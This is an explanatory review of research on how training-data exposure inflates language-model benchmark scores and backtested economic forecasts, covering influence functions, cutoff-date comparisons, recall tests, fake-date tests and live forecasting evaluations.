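Here ∇f is the rate at which the log of the answer's probability changes with each parameter, and ∇L is the same for the model's loss on the document. The matrix G describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. For example, a model might have a single parameter, with G + λ equal to 6. If raising the parameter by one unit would increase the answer's log probability by 2 and reduce the document's loss by 3, the influence is −2 × (−3)/6 = 1. If G + λ were 12, the influence would be 0.5, because the same extra weight on the document would move the parameter half as far.

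The researchers applied this to OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an earlier Allen Institute model whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers from its training data and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one generated question from each. For every question, they ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by influence.

| Position of the source paper | Fill-in-the-blank | Generated question |
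|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| In the top three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |

The model had trained on all of these papers, so rewriting a question weakened its link to the source paper without changing the model's exposure to that paper. Some of the link remained, since the source paper ranked first for 7 of the 40 generated questions, compared with once in 10,000 rankings by chance.

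This is weaker evidence of recall than it may seem, because a fill-in-the-blank question shares its wording with the paper, and texts with the same wording tend to push the parameters in the same direction. The formula would also score a paper that the model had never seen. A comparison with such papers would show how much of the 77.5% comes from shared wording alone. The ranking also doesn't show whether reading the paper helped the model answer correctly.

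### Why accuracy may not fall

The simplest explanation for the stable accuracy on generated questions is that the models work out the answers, so having read the theorem makes little difference. Or they may have stored the theorem but fail to recall it because the question doesn't resemble the paper closely enough. In that case, a person who asks about the theorem in the paper's own words could get a better answer than one would expect from the test.

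The LiveCodeBench experiment supports the second explanation, at least for GPT-4o. If the model had solved the original problems by reasoning alone, rewording them should not have changed the pattern. The evidence is less direct for the research papers. A tester could restore some of each paper's original wording in the question and check whether this helps more for papers from before the cutoff.

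The choice between these explanations matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the score is inflated. If the models don't need recall, or if the wording prevents it, exposure to the papers adds little to the score on the generated questions. The score is then a fair measure of what the models can do without remembering the papers, even if they trained on them.

A less reassuring possibility is that exposure helps with the older questions but something else helps as much with the newer ones. The rise of 2.19 points suggests that there is such a factor. It could be familiarity with current topics, as *RealMath* proposes, or the newer questions could be easier, since Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers on arXiv may include more trivial results. If models without any exposure would have scored 5 points higher on the newer questions than on the older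 ones, a rise of 2.19 points would hide nearly 3 points of inflation in the older scores.

Exposure can also raise accuracy on questions from both before and after the cutoff, as it did on both seen and unseen murder mysteries in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments. A date test would miss this kind of gain.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that scores before and after a cutoff are not enough to show how much exposure inflated the earlier score. If a model answers 60% of the earlier questions correctly, the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 60 points, and adding more questions doesn't narrow the range. This range is a worst case because it allows accuracy without exposure to vary with date in any way. But smaller variations are common. In one of the paper's checks, four of five leading models did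 better on the older half of a set of forecasting questions, although all the outcomes came after the models' cutoffs.

Difficulty can also change quickly. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) reports that o4-mini-high's Codeforces rating dropped from above 2300 to around 1900 within a few recent contests, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points. The paper suggests that contest organisers had begun to choose problems that are hard for models, to stop contestants from using models to cheat. A tester who saw only the falling ratings might attribute them to memorization.

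A second model can help remove such effects. Zhang and Stadie measured how much a model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell at its cutoff, then subtracted the fall at the same date for models with cutoffs in 2025, later than all the problems. The comparison models had no cutoff at that date, so any change in their accuracy should reflect the problems. If one model's accuracy falls by 15 points and the comparison models' accuracy falls by 6, the estimated effect of the cutoff is 9 points.

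| Model | Cutoff | Extra fall (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 | above zero |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 | above zero |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | −5.8 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | 5.1 | −1.3 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to 7.5 |

Scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a clear extra drop only at each model's own training cutoff, not at the other dates tested. This is good evidence that exposure had raised their scores on the older problems, because changing difficulty or a gradual loss of familiarity would be unlikely to produce an extra drop at a different date for each model, matching its cutoff.

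The results for the other four models are harder to interpret. The intervals for GPT-5 Mini and Kimi are wide enough to allow several points of inflation. DeepSeek's clearest falls came in April and May 2024, before its supposed cutoff. Zhang and Stadie suspect that its exposure was spread over the spring, though the cutoff date may also be wrong. GPT-5's result was negative because the comparison models gained more than it did on the newer problems, which probably means they were unsuitable. A poor choice of comparison models can therefore shift the estimate by more than the whole effect for GPT-4o.

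Difficulty may matter less if the tester compares something other than accuracy. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) calculates a contamination score from how examples in the prompt affect a model. For benchmarks with a new edition every year, the median score was 5 to 15 points lower for editions dated after the cutoff in all six models tested. This is evidence that the models had seen the older editions, but it does not measure how much that raised their accuracy.

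### Uncertain cutoffs and later training

All these comparisons depend on an accurate cutoff date. If a model's training data extend beyond the stated cutoff, some of the "new" questions are familiar, and the measured fall in accuracy is too small. When the developer collects the data, the web still has few copies of questions from the last months before the cutoff, so accuracy may start to decline well before the stated date.

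Later training stages make a single cutoff less meaningful. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that Nvidia's pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra end in September 2025, while its post-training data run to May 2026. A problem from January 2026 would count as new by the pretraining cutoff but not by the post-training cutoff. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources the review examined, so a tester first has to estimate one from the models' answers.

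Recent cutoffs also leave few new questions for testing a model. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, some leading models have cutoffs in mid-2026, so only a few months of problems are new to them. LiveCodeBench collected about 40 problems a month in its first year. At that rate, four months would supply about 160, and the score of a model that solved half of them would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Score inflation of 2 or 3 points would be very hard to detect, even if the older and newer problems were equally difficult.

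## Economic forecasts tested on outcomes the model had read about

Economists usually test a forecasting method by *backtesting*, which means applying it to past data and comparing its forecasts with what happened. They can fit a conventional statistical model to data up to March 2007, have it forecast April, then add April's data and have it forecast May. Retraining a large language model for every month would cost too much, so researchers often give a finished model a news story from March 2007 and ask what will happen next.

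A forecast of a past outcome is easy to check because the closing price or official figure is on record. But the training data probably contained that record too, along with years of commentary on what happened and why. Even if the model is given only a news story from March 2007, its parameters reflect much that people wrote later. Economists call the resulting error *lookahead bias*, and it can also affect tasks that don't look like forecasts. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of rating the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on earlier text might rate it as optimistic, while a model whose training data cover the 2008 crisis might rate it as negative. Both models should still produce the same list of companies named in the article.

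### Recall of indices and economic series

With economic data, researchers can test a model's memory directly by asking for the number, whereas the date test in the previous section infers memory from a fall in accuracy. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the name of a series and a date. They compared its answers for January 1990 to September 2023 with those for October 2023 to February 2025, after its training cutoff. The table shows the average size of its errors.

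| Series | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Dow Jones, daily close | 0.53% | 13.01% |

The government publishes the unemployment rate to one decimal place, so an average error of 0.03 points means that most answers were exactly right.

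The error for the stock indices would be much larger after the cutoff even if the model remembered no particular days. A model that has stored only the rough level of the S&P 500 in 2023 will guess far too low for 2025, because the index rose. When the researchers also supplied the two previous closing values, the average error was small both before the cutoff (0.50%) and after it (0.64%), because the previous day's close is already a good guess. Whether the index rose or fell that day is a better test of memory. GPT-4o got this right 80.8% of the time before the cutoff and 54.4% after it.

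Recall was weaker for companies that people write less about, just as it was for trivia questions with few relevant documents. For month-end share prices from 2014 to 2023, the average error was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. In a test that included the two previous months' prices in the prompt, GPT-4o got the direction right for 72% to 76% of shares after the cutoff, about as often as before it. Nobody is known to forecast monthly share prices that well, so the scoring of direction was probably faulty.

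### Telling the model to ignore later events

A common remedy is to instruct the model to use only what was known at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no knowledge from after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. When they put the instruction only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question), the model was right for 98.0% of the quarters after 2010 and 97.6% of the earlier ones. It was evidently still using the later data.

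The result depended on where the instruction appeared. When the question repeated the instruction, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the other 13. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even this lower accuracy would not be a fair measure of forecasting skill, because it's impossible to tell from the answers whether the model made a real forecast without the later data or used its memory to imitate a less informed forecaster.

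A stricter instruction failed more clearly. The researchers asked the model for the S&P 500's closing value on each day and told it to use nothing it knew from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81%, hardly worse than the 0.61% without the instruction.

### Removing names and dates

Another remedy is to remove whatever identifies the company and the period. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this with transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss their company's latest results. A program replaced all names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. In a wider sample, it identified the company in 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of calls by small ones. One example, from the furniture maker Ethan Allen, mentioned only things like production delays, a retail division and a change in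 tax law, yet GPT-4o named the company, the quarter and the year.

That example is unusual, because GPT-4o found the right quarter and year for only 6% to 8% of the calls in the wider sample. Without the date it could not have recalled a particular outcome, though recognising Nvidia is enough to guess that the share price later rose. The model could also identify companies from text it had not seen in training. Given at least ten masked headlines about one company from one month, it named the company for 21% of the groups from before the cutoff and 29% of the 133 groups from after it. It did much worse with single headlines. For the largest companies, GPT-4o was right 7.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for always naming the company with the most headlines.

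Masking seems to have worked better in a recent trading experiment. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) had AI agents bet on share prices before 598 earnings announcements by large American companies. In one version the agents saw the company's name, and in the other they saw an alias, with names and dates removed and prices rescaled. When it saw the name, an agent based on Google's Gemini earned 0.326% per announcement before its training cutoff and lost 0.255% after it. The gain did not appear in the masked version.

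Wang also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna about the same announcements, giving it only the ticker symbol and the dates. It predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of the announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. The first figure is too high for chance, but the difference between the two is less certain, because its standard error would be about 4 points even if the cutoff had divided the announcements equally.

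*MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) had GPT-4.1 mini divide a portfolio among five asset classes every month and compared its returns with those of an equal split. Adjusted for risk, the model beat the equal split by 0.08 points a month over the 50 months before its training cutoff and trailed it by 0.08 points a month over the 21 months after. The advantage before the cutoff remained when the researchers removed all the dates, but nothing else, from the prompt.

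Prices in the prompt may have identified the period well enough for the model to recall what came next. Wu and colleagues found that the models they tested could recall the following month's returns from a date alone, but could hardly do so for dates after their training cutoffs. However, the advantage may not have come from memory. The difference between the two periods could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.36), and the model's usual choices may have happened to suit the earlier market.

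Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that, in earlier work, removing company names from headlines improved forecasts within the training period. That work suggested that general knowledge of a company distracts the model from the news, and that this distraction outweighed any benefit from memory. A backtest that keeps the names can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

### Asking about a company and a date

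Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure recall separately for each forecast instead of trying to prevent it. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model whose training data end in December 2023, and 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. For each headline they asked the model two separate questions:

- The first gives the headline and asks whether the news is good, bad or neutral for the share price. The answer becomes a signal S of 1, −1 or 0.
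- The second gives only the company and the next trading day, and asks whether the share price went up or down. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown".

They then read off the probability of each possible answer to the second question and compute a recall score:

R = P(up) + P(down)

The score is near 1 if the model gives a direction and near 0 if it answers "unknown". The prompt contains no news, so any direction the model gives must come from something it learned in training.

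On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. The next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. When Gao and colleagues asked Llama which way Kodak's shares moved on July 29, it gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. This shows that Llama recalled the rise, but not that recall changed its forecast. The headline in the first question was "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", and a model with no memory of the rise would also call that good news.

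A high score doesn't mean that the memory is correct, either. The researchers found that P(up) − P(down) was only weakly related to the actual return. Going from a certain "down" to a certain "up" was associated with a return only about half a percentage point higher, while the standard deviation of daily returns was about 4.3 points. Many of the confident answers must therefore have been guesses.

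### The regression with an interaction term

To find out whether recall affects the forecasts, Gao and colleagues fitted this equation to the next day's returns:

return = φ × S + η × R + δ × (S × R) + company effect + date effect + error

The interaction term S × R lets the effect of the signal vary with recall. One step up in the signal, say from neutral to good, goes with a return that is φ + δ × R higher. If δ is positive, the signal predicts returns better where the model's recall is higher.

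Why this should point to memory follows from a simple model of a contaminated forecast:

forecast = μ + γ × L × ε

μ is the best forecast anyone could have made at the time, and ε is the part of the return that nobody could have foreseen. L is how strongly the model has stored the outcome, and γ is how much of that memory enters its forecasts. If γ is positive, the forecast contains some of ε wherever L is high, and there it will match the return more closely than a forecast made without knowing the outcome could. The forecast contains none of ε if γ is zero, however much the model has stored. The model has stored no outcomes from after its cutoff, so for those dates L is zero, the memory term disappears, and δ should disappear too.

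The test can miss very strong memory. In this model, with V as the variance of μ and σ² as the variance of ε, the slope of returns on forecasts is

slope = (V + γLσ²) / (V + γ²L²σ²)

Returns are mostly unpredictable, so suppose σ² is 99 times V. With no memory, the slope is 1. If a tenth of ε enters the forecast, the slope is about 5.5. If all of ε enters, the slope is 1 again, because the forecast then equals the outcome. Gao and colleagues therefore have to assume that the slope does not fall as recall rises. This assumption is more plausible for their actual signal, which has only three values and so can't grow to match a large return.

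They repeated the test with earnings calls. From each call, Llama predicted the company's capital spending two quarters later, as a percentage of its assets. This sample had about 107,000 observations from 2006 to 2020. In the table, t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Share returns | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the signal, ignoring recall | 0.21 points | 0.547 points |
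| Interaction (δ) | 0.162 (t = 3.64) | 0.512 (t = 2.01) |
| Extra effect if recall is one standard deviation higher | 0.067 points | 0.065 points |
| Extra effect relative to the first row | 32% | 12% |

The 32% compares forecasts at different levels of recall, so it is not the share of the signal's overall effect that comes from memory. In the same regression, the signal's effect on returns was 0.141 points at zero recall, a third lower than the overall 0.21. If the whole interaction came from memory, memory would account for roughly a third of the average effect. The result for capital spending is less certain because it is barely significant and only 2% of the observations had a recall score above 0.5.

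### Why well-remembered events may be easier to forecast

The test assumes that nothing besides recall makes forecasts more accurate where recall is high. The average recall score for share prices peaked at about 0.88 in 2020. Prices also moved sharply that year, so good or bad news probably went with larger returns whether or not the model had memorized them. The date effects in the regression remove differences in average returns between days, but not in how strongly prices react to news. A regression could control for this by letting the signal's effect vary with volatility or company size as well as recall. The main regressions instead add the model's confidence in its rating of the headline, which leaves δ almost unchanged.

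Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, found a similar pattern for outcomes the models could not have remembered. They asked four leading models from the first half of 2026 about events on Polymarket, a site where people bet on the news. Some had ended in 2023 or 2024, and others would not end until September 2026 or later. For each future event, they checked how well each model recalled the ten most similar past events. When a model recalled those past events better, its forecast was closer to the market's price, after allowing for differences between models and between events.

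Market prices are only a substitute for outcomes, and Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge that good coverage in the training data may have improved both recall and forecasts. Gao and colleagues' test has the same problem. A model that has read a lot about a company may recall its share price on a given day and also judge news about it better. Better judgment is real skill, but it would make δ positive too.

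The period after the cutoff does little here to separate the explanations. The interaction was no longer significant in 2024 (t = 1.06), but Llama answered "unknown" to almost every question about that year, and its recall score never reached 0.0001. With so little variation in recall, the regression could hardly have detected an interaction, whatever its cause.

The headline signal still predicted returns in 2024, which is the more informative result from that year. A one-step increase in the signal was associated with a return 0.436 points higher (t = 6.47), about twice the effect in the training period. Memory of the outcomes cannot explain this. Removing memory should have made the effect smaller, so the increase also shows how much the effect can vary for other reasons. For capital spending, the effect fell from 0.547 to 0.230 points, but the two figures are not directly comparable because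 the second covers only three quarters and compares companies within broad industries.

### Fake dates

*Fake Date Tests* (2026), by Eliseev and Seleznev of the Bank of Russia, tests whether a model's economic forecasts change when the same figures are given a different date. One prompt gives the date as May 15, 2005, with an interest rate of 3.0%, GDP growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. It instructs the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002 and to forecast the interest rate a year later. A second prompt has the same figures and instruction, but the date is February 15, 2030. If the model follows the instruction, its two forecasts should be about the same.

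They did this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and also asked for forecasts of inflation and GDP growth. They collected 100 answers to each prompt and compared the two sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. They tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, three leading open-weight models of 2025, and none passed.

In a published answer to the 2005 prompt, Kimi-K2 reasoned from the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s and forecast a rate of 5.0%. The Federal Reserve raised its target to 5.0% in May 2006. One correct answer may be luck, but a sensible explanation is little protection against lookahead bias, because the model can produce the same explanation whether or not the number came from memory.

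Failing the test does not prove that the historical forecast used later knowledge. A model might follow the instruction for 2005 but use what it learned about the pandemic when the date is 2030, or it might react to the date itself. To check the second possibility, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the cutoff in the instruction to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat, but usually much less than they did between real and fake dates. Lookahead bias therefore remains the most likely explanation, though the test doesn't measure how much that bias improves a model's accuracy.

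A second version moves the cutoff in the instruction to the forecast date, as in an ordinary backtest. The models failed this too, but this failure could have another cause. A model's training data contains a great deal about the politics and economy of 2005 that was public at the time, but nothing comparable for 2030. Using that background is legitimate in a forecast for 2005, but it makes the backtest a poor guide to the model's future accuracy, because the model will have less background on the months after its training ended.

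### Models trained only on text up to a date

Researchers can avoid lookahead bias altogether by training a separate model for each year, only on text from before that year. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue in *Large Language Models* that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design, and training separate yearly models is the most direct way to do so.

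Such models also make it possible to measure the bias. *DatedGPT* (2026) has a model trained on text up to the previous year rate each year's headlines, then has the newest model in the same family rate them too. It splits the newer model's rating into the older model's rating and the difference between the two:

return = β₁ × older rating + β₂ × (newer rating − older rating) + company effect + date effect + error

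If β₂ is positive, the newer model adds information that helps predict returns. *DatedGPT* concludes that lookahead bias inflates measured performance. Its test has an advantage over Gao and colleagues' because both models rate the same headlines, so heavily covered companies can't produce the result merely by being easier to forecast.

Eliseev and Seleznev note that all such models they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading ones. One of the larger models, by Kelly and colleagues (2026), has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. A backtest with such a model can avoid lookahead bias, but its result may not apply to the much stronger models that people use.

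### Forecasts made before the outcome

The only way to test a leading model without this problem is to record its forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Several benchmarks now do this, including ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2025, and Prophet Arena. Bhaskara and colleagues summarise the Prophet Arena results as showing that models have meaningful forecasting ability but give less well calibrated probabilities than prediction markets do.

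The most direct evidence on economic data comes from LiveMacroEval, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* Four models with web search estimated 16 American indicators, such as inflation, employment and housing starts, every hour until each official release. The evaluation covered releases from December 2025 to early May 2026. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

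The comparison was mainly with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. Zhao and colleagues score an agent by how well its estimates predict the stock market's reaction to a release. The market reacts to the surprise, meaning the difference between the published figure and the consensus, so they first estimate from past data how far a surprise in each indicator usually moves share prices. They then compute

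score = (C − M) / (C + M)

where M is the sum of the squared errors in the agent's predicted market movements. C is the same sum for the consensus, which by definition predicts no surprise and so no movement. Suppose that an agent's estimate of inflation implies a fall of 0.15% in share prices, and they fall by 0.20%. The agent's squared error is 0.0025 and that of the consensus is 0.04, so for this release alone the score is 0.0375/0.0425, or 0.88. A score of 0 means that the agent did as well as the consensus.

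GPT-5 tied with the consensus, scoring 0.004, and the other three models scored modestly below it. Three of the four, including GPT-5, did better than a standard statistical forecast, and the smaller Qwen3 about matched it. On average the models did well on industrial activity and housing supply. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index that the Federal Reserve targets accounted for 87% of their shortfall.

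A tie on this score is not very demanding, because an agent that copied the consensus would get exactly 0. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no sign of it. But staying close to the consensus does help. In July and August 2026, they compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own with a team of agents based on the same model. The single agent scored −0.080 and predicted surprises that were too large on average. The team scored 0.020. Its predicted surprises were about a quarter as large as the single agent's, and it got their direction right more often (54% of releases compared with 38%).

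The hundreds of thousands of hourly estimates also cover few outcomes, no more than about 80 official releases. In a second comparison, each agent placed a simulated bet every hour at Polymarket prices. Three of the four agents earned more on GDP than bets based on the Atlanta Federal Reserve's published estimate, but GPT-5's 1,423 bets in one period all depended on a single GDP figure. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Federal Reserve and the Bloomberg consensus beat all four agents.

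LiveMacroEval partly measures agents' ability to find and use current information. When the researchers let the agents keep running after a figure was published, the agents' estimates moved to that figure, so a backtest with web search would leak the answer.

Other live results are less encouraging. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) cites LiveTradeBench, in which models that excelled on fixed benchmarks did worse in real-time trading. None of the agents in Wang's study reliably made money on events from July 2026 onwards, after every model's cutoff. But trading is harder than estimating an indicator, since an accurate forecast earns nothing if the price already reflects it.

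GPT-4o's answers for 1990 to 2023 would suggest that it can estimate the unemployment rate almost exactly, which no economist can do. In LiveMacroEval, the newer GPT-5, with web search, only matched the economists. It made its estimates before the figures were published, so its skill is real, but far below what a test on past data would suggest.

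## Experiments, calculations and proofs with no published answer

A social scientist who has run an experiment but not yet published it can ask a model to predict the result, much as LiveMacroEval tests models on economic figures before their release. A mathematician can ask for a proof that nobody has found. The model can't have stored the answer in either case, though it may have stored a lot that helps to find it.

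### Predicting survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups of people and then ask them all the same question. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants, for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They described a hypothetical American to GPT-4, gave it the text and the question, and had it estimate that person's answer. They then calculated the predicted effect as the difference between two groups' average simulated answers.

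The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90. A drop would have suggested recall, and there was none. But the two groups of studies were not matched, and a correlation also depends on how much the effects vary, so a few very large effects can raise it even if the typical forecast is no better.

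A correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it would be a perfect 1 even if every prediction were exactly double the true effect. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones in the study, whose final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Someone choosing between two vaccination messages could therefore use the model to pick the better one, but would overestimate that message's effect. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so their errors must partly differ.

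The final version also covers 15 megastudies, each of which tests many interventions against the same outcome. The correlations there were lower, which may be partly because interventions with the same goal often have similar effects and so are hard to rank. They were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 predicted the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions about as well as human experts did. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations between predicted and actual results of 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

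These results come from well-studied areas of research. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that researchers have mostly tested simulated participants with established methods on the populations that social scientists study most. An unpublished survey experiment on American adults resembles many published ones, so a model can be familiar with this kind of experiment even when the result is new.

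### Field experiments in economics

A field experiment tests an intervention in ordinary life, for example by giving some families housing vouchers and later comparing their employment with other families'. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) uses 1,261 conclusions from 276 such experiments in leading economics journals. Claude 3 Opus wrote two false alternatives for each conclusion, one with the effect reversed and one with no effect. Given the design of the experiment, GPT-4o picked the true conclusion 78% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%, but journals prefer to publish effects, so a model that never chose "no effect" could get about half right by guessing between the other two options.

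GPT-4o was more accurate on papers from 2024, after its October 2023 training cutoff, than on papers from any earlier year. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that memorization is not a serious problem, but GPT-4o may have been trained on many of the 2024 results, because economists often circulate drafts for years before a journal publishes them.

The researchers asked each question 20 times. The model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%. Repeating a question would therefore reveal few of the model's mistakes. The researchers link the failures to subjects such as ethnicity and ethical dilemmas, but their regressions on subject and tone explain at most 8% of the variation in accuracy.

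### Twelve experiments on food policy

In *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions*, Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on results from published studies of what people eat, buy and throw away, to predict whether an intervention had a positive or negative effect. The model was right for 79% of the published results held back from fine-tuning, though it may have seen those studies in pretraining. On 12 unpublished experiments, its accuracy fell to 55%, an average of 6.6 correct predictions. Always answering "negative" would have given 50%.

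Twelve cases leave a lot of room for chance. The standard error of the 55% is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 12) ≈ 0.14

or 14 points, so a rough 95% range runs from 27% to 83%. A model with a true accuracy of 79% would get seven or fewer right about 9% of the time, and six or fewer about 2% of the time. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole drop, but not an impossible one. The 12 experiments also come from only two papers, and if they resemble one another they provide less information than 12 separate ones. Averaging over repeated runs doesn't help with this, because it reduces only the randomness in the model's answers. Bringing the standard error down to 5 points would take about 100 experiments.

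The drop may not come from lost recall either, because two of the 12 experiments paid people to change their behaviour, and few of the studies used for fine-tuning did. Without those two, the average error in the predicted effect size shrank from −1.368 to 0.097 standard deviations. The 79% may also be too high. Kaiser and colleagues tried four prompt formats, two of which gave only 23% and 37%, and choosing the format with the best score tends to favour one that did well by luck.

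### Forecasts from registered plans

Economists often publicly register the plan of an experiment before they have results. In a larger study, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (November 2026), Vivalt gave current models such plans and asked them to forecast the size of each effect without web search. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026.

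Vivalt expresses effects in standard deviations of the outcome. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a teaching method that adds one point has an effect of 0.1. The table shows the mean squared error for the 21 papers with results from May 2026 or later, which is after every model's cutoff. The last two rows are simple benchmarks.

| Forecast | Training or knowledge cutoff | Mean squared error |
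|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.0348 |
| Always zero | | 0.0400 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 39% lower than the better benchmark's, and its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Some of the error is sampling noise in the experiments, which no forecaster could predict. After adjusting for this noise where the data allowed, Astra's error was 55% lower than the benchmark's.

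The table also gives good evidence that leaked results don't explain the models' accuracy. A seminar talk or an early abstract might have revealed a finding before May 2026, and models with later cutoffs would have been more likely to learn it. But Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data end at least eight months before the results appeared, did almost as well as Astra. Vivalt also removed the papers that each model forecast most accurately, where leaks would be most likely, and the models still beat the benchmark with about half of the papers removed.

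Each model also gave a range that was meant to contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time for five of the six models, and 65% of the time for GPT-5.1. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so they give a user some warning of a poor forecast.

The benchmarks are easy to beat because the average effect in other papers contains no information about the specific intervention. Vivalt did not have people forecast the same effects. Plans also often state how large an effect the researchers expect or hope to detect, which a model can use as a starting point. But leaving out papers whose plans reported pilot findings made little difference.

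The sample favours well-documented experiments. Most of the 14,103 questions that Vivalt extracted from the plans had no matching result in the finished paper. Models also tended to forecast more accurately when the plan was longer, so they are probably less accurate on loosely described interventions.

### Unpublished physics calculations

Calculations have the advantage that their right answers contain no sampling noise. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for research problems whose answers appeared in no public source. They collected 50 problems, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. They gave each problem enough numerical values to make its answer a specific number or series of numbers that would be hard to guess.

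Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed a condition. One such paper concerns the Page time, a quantity in the theory of how information leaves a black hole, in five-dimensional spacetime. The problem based on it is to find the Page time in four dimensions. The solver has to adapt the equations and solve them numerically, with special care near the points where they break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

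Each AI agent attempted all 50 problems once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's solutions cost less than $3 each on average. With web search, it failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution involved some play on the terms of the question.

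Some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that a solution had leaked to a developer. The best evidence against a leak is that Astra did not repeat the mistakes in the answer key, as a model that had memorized leaked solutions would have. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected results agreed with Astra's.

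The answers were new, but many of the problems depended on formulas from existing research papers. The agents did nearly as well without looking those papers up. For one problem, a person would need the background paper just to understand the notation. The researchers conclude that leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature.

A similar published case can also mislead a model. Gemini and GLM applied the published five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional Page time problem. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 with web search used starting values from a relevant paper instead of those given in the question. It did not make that mistake without web access.

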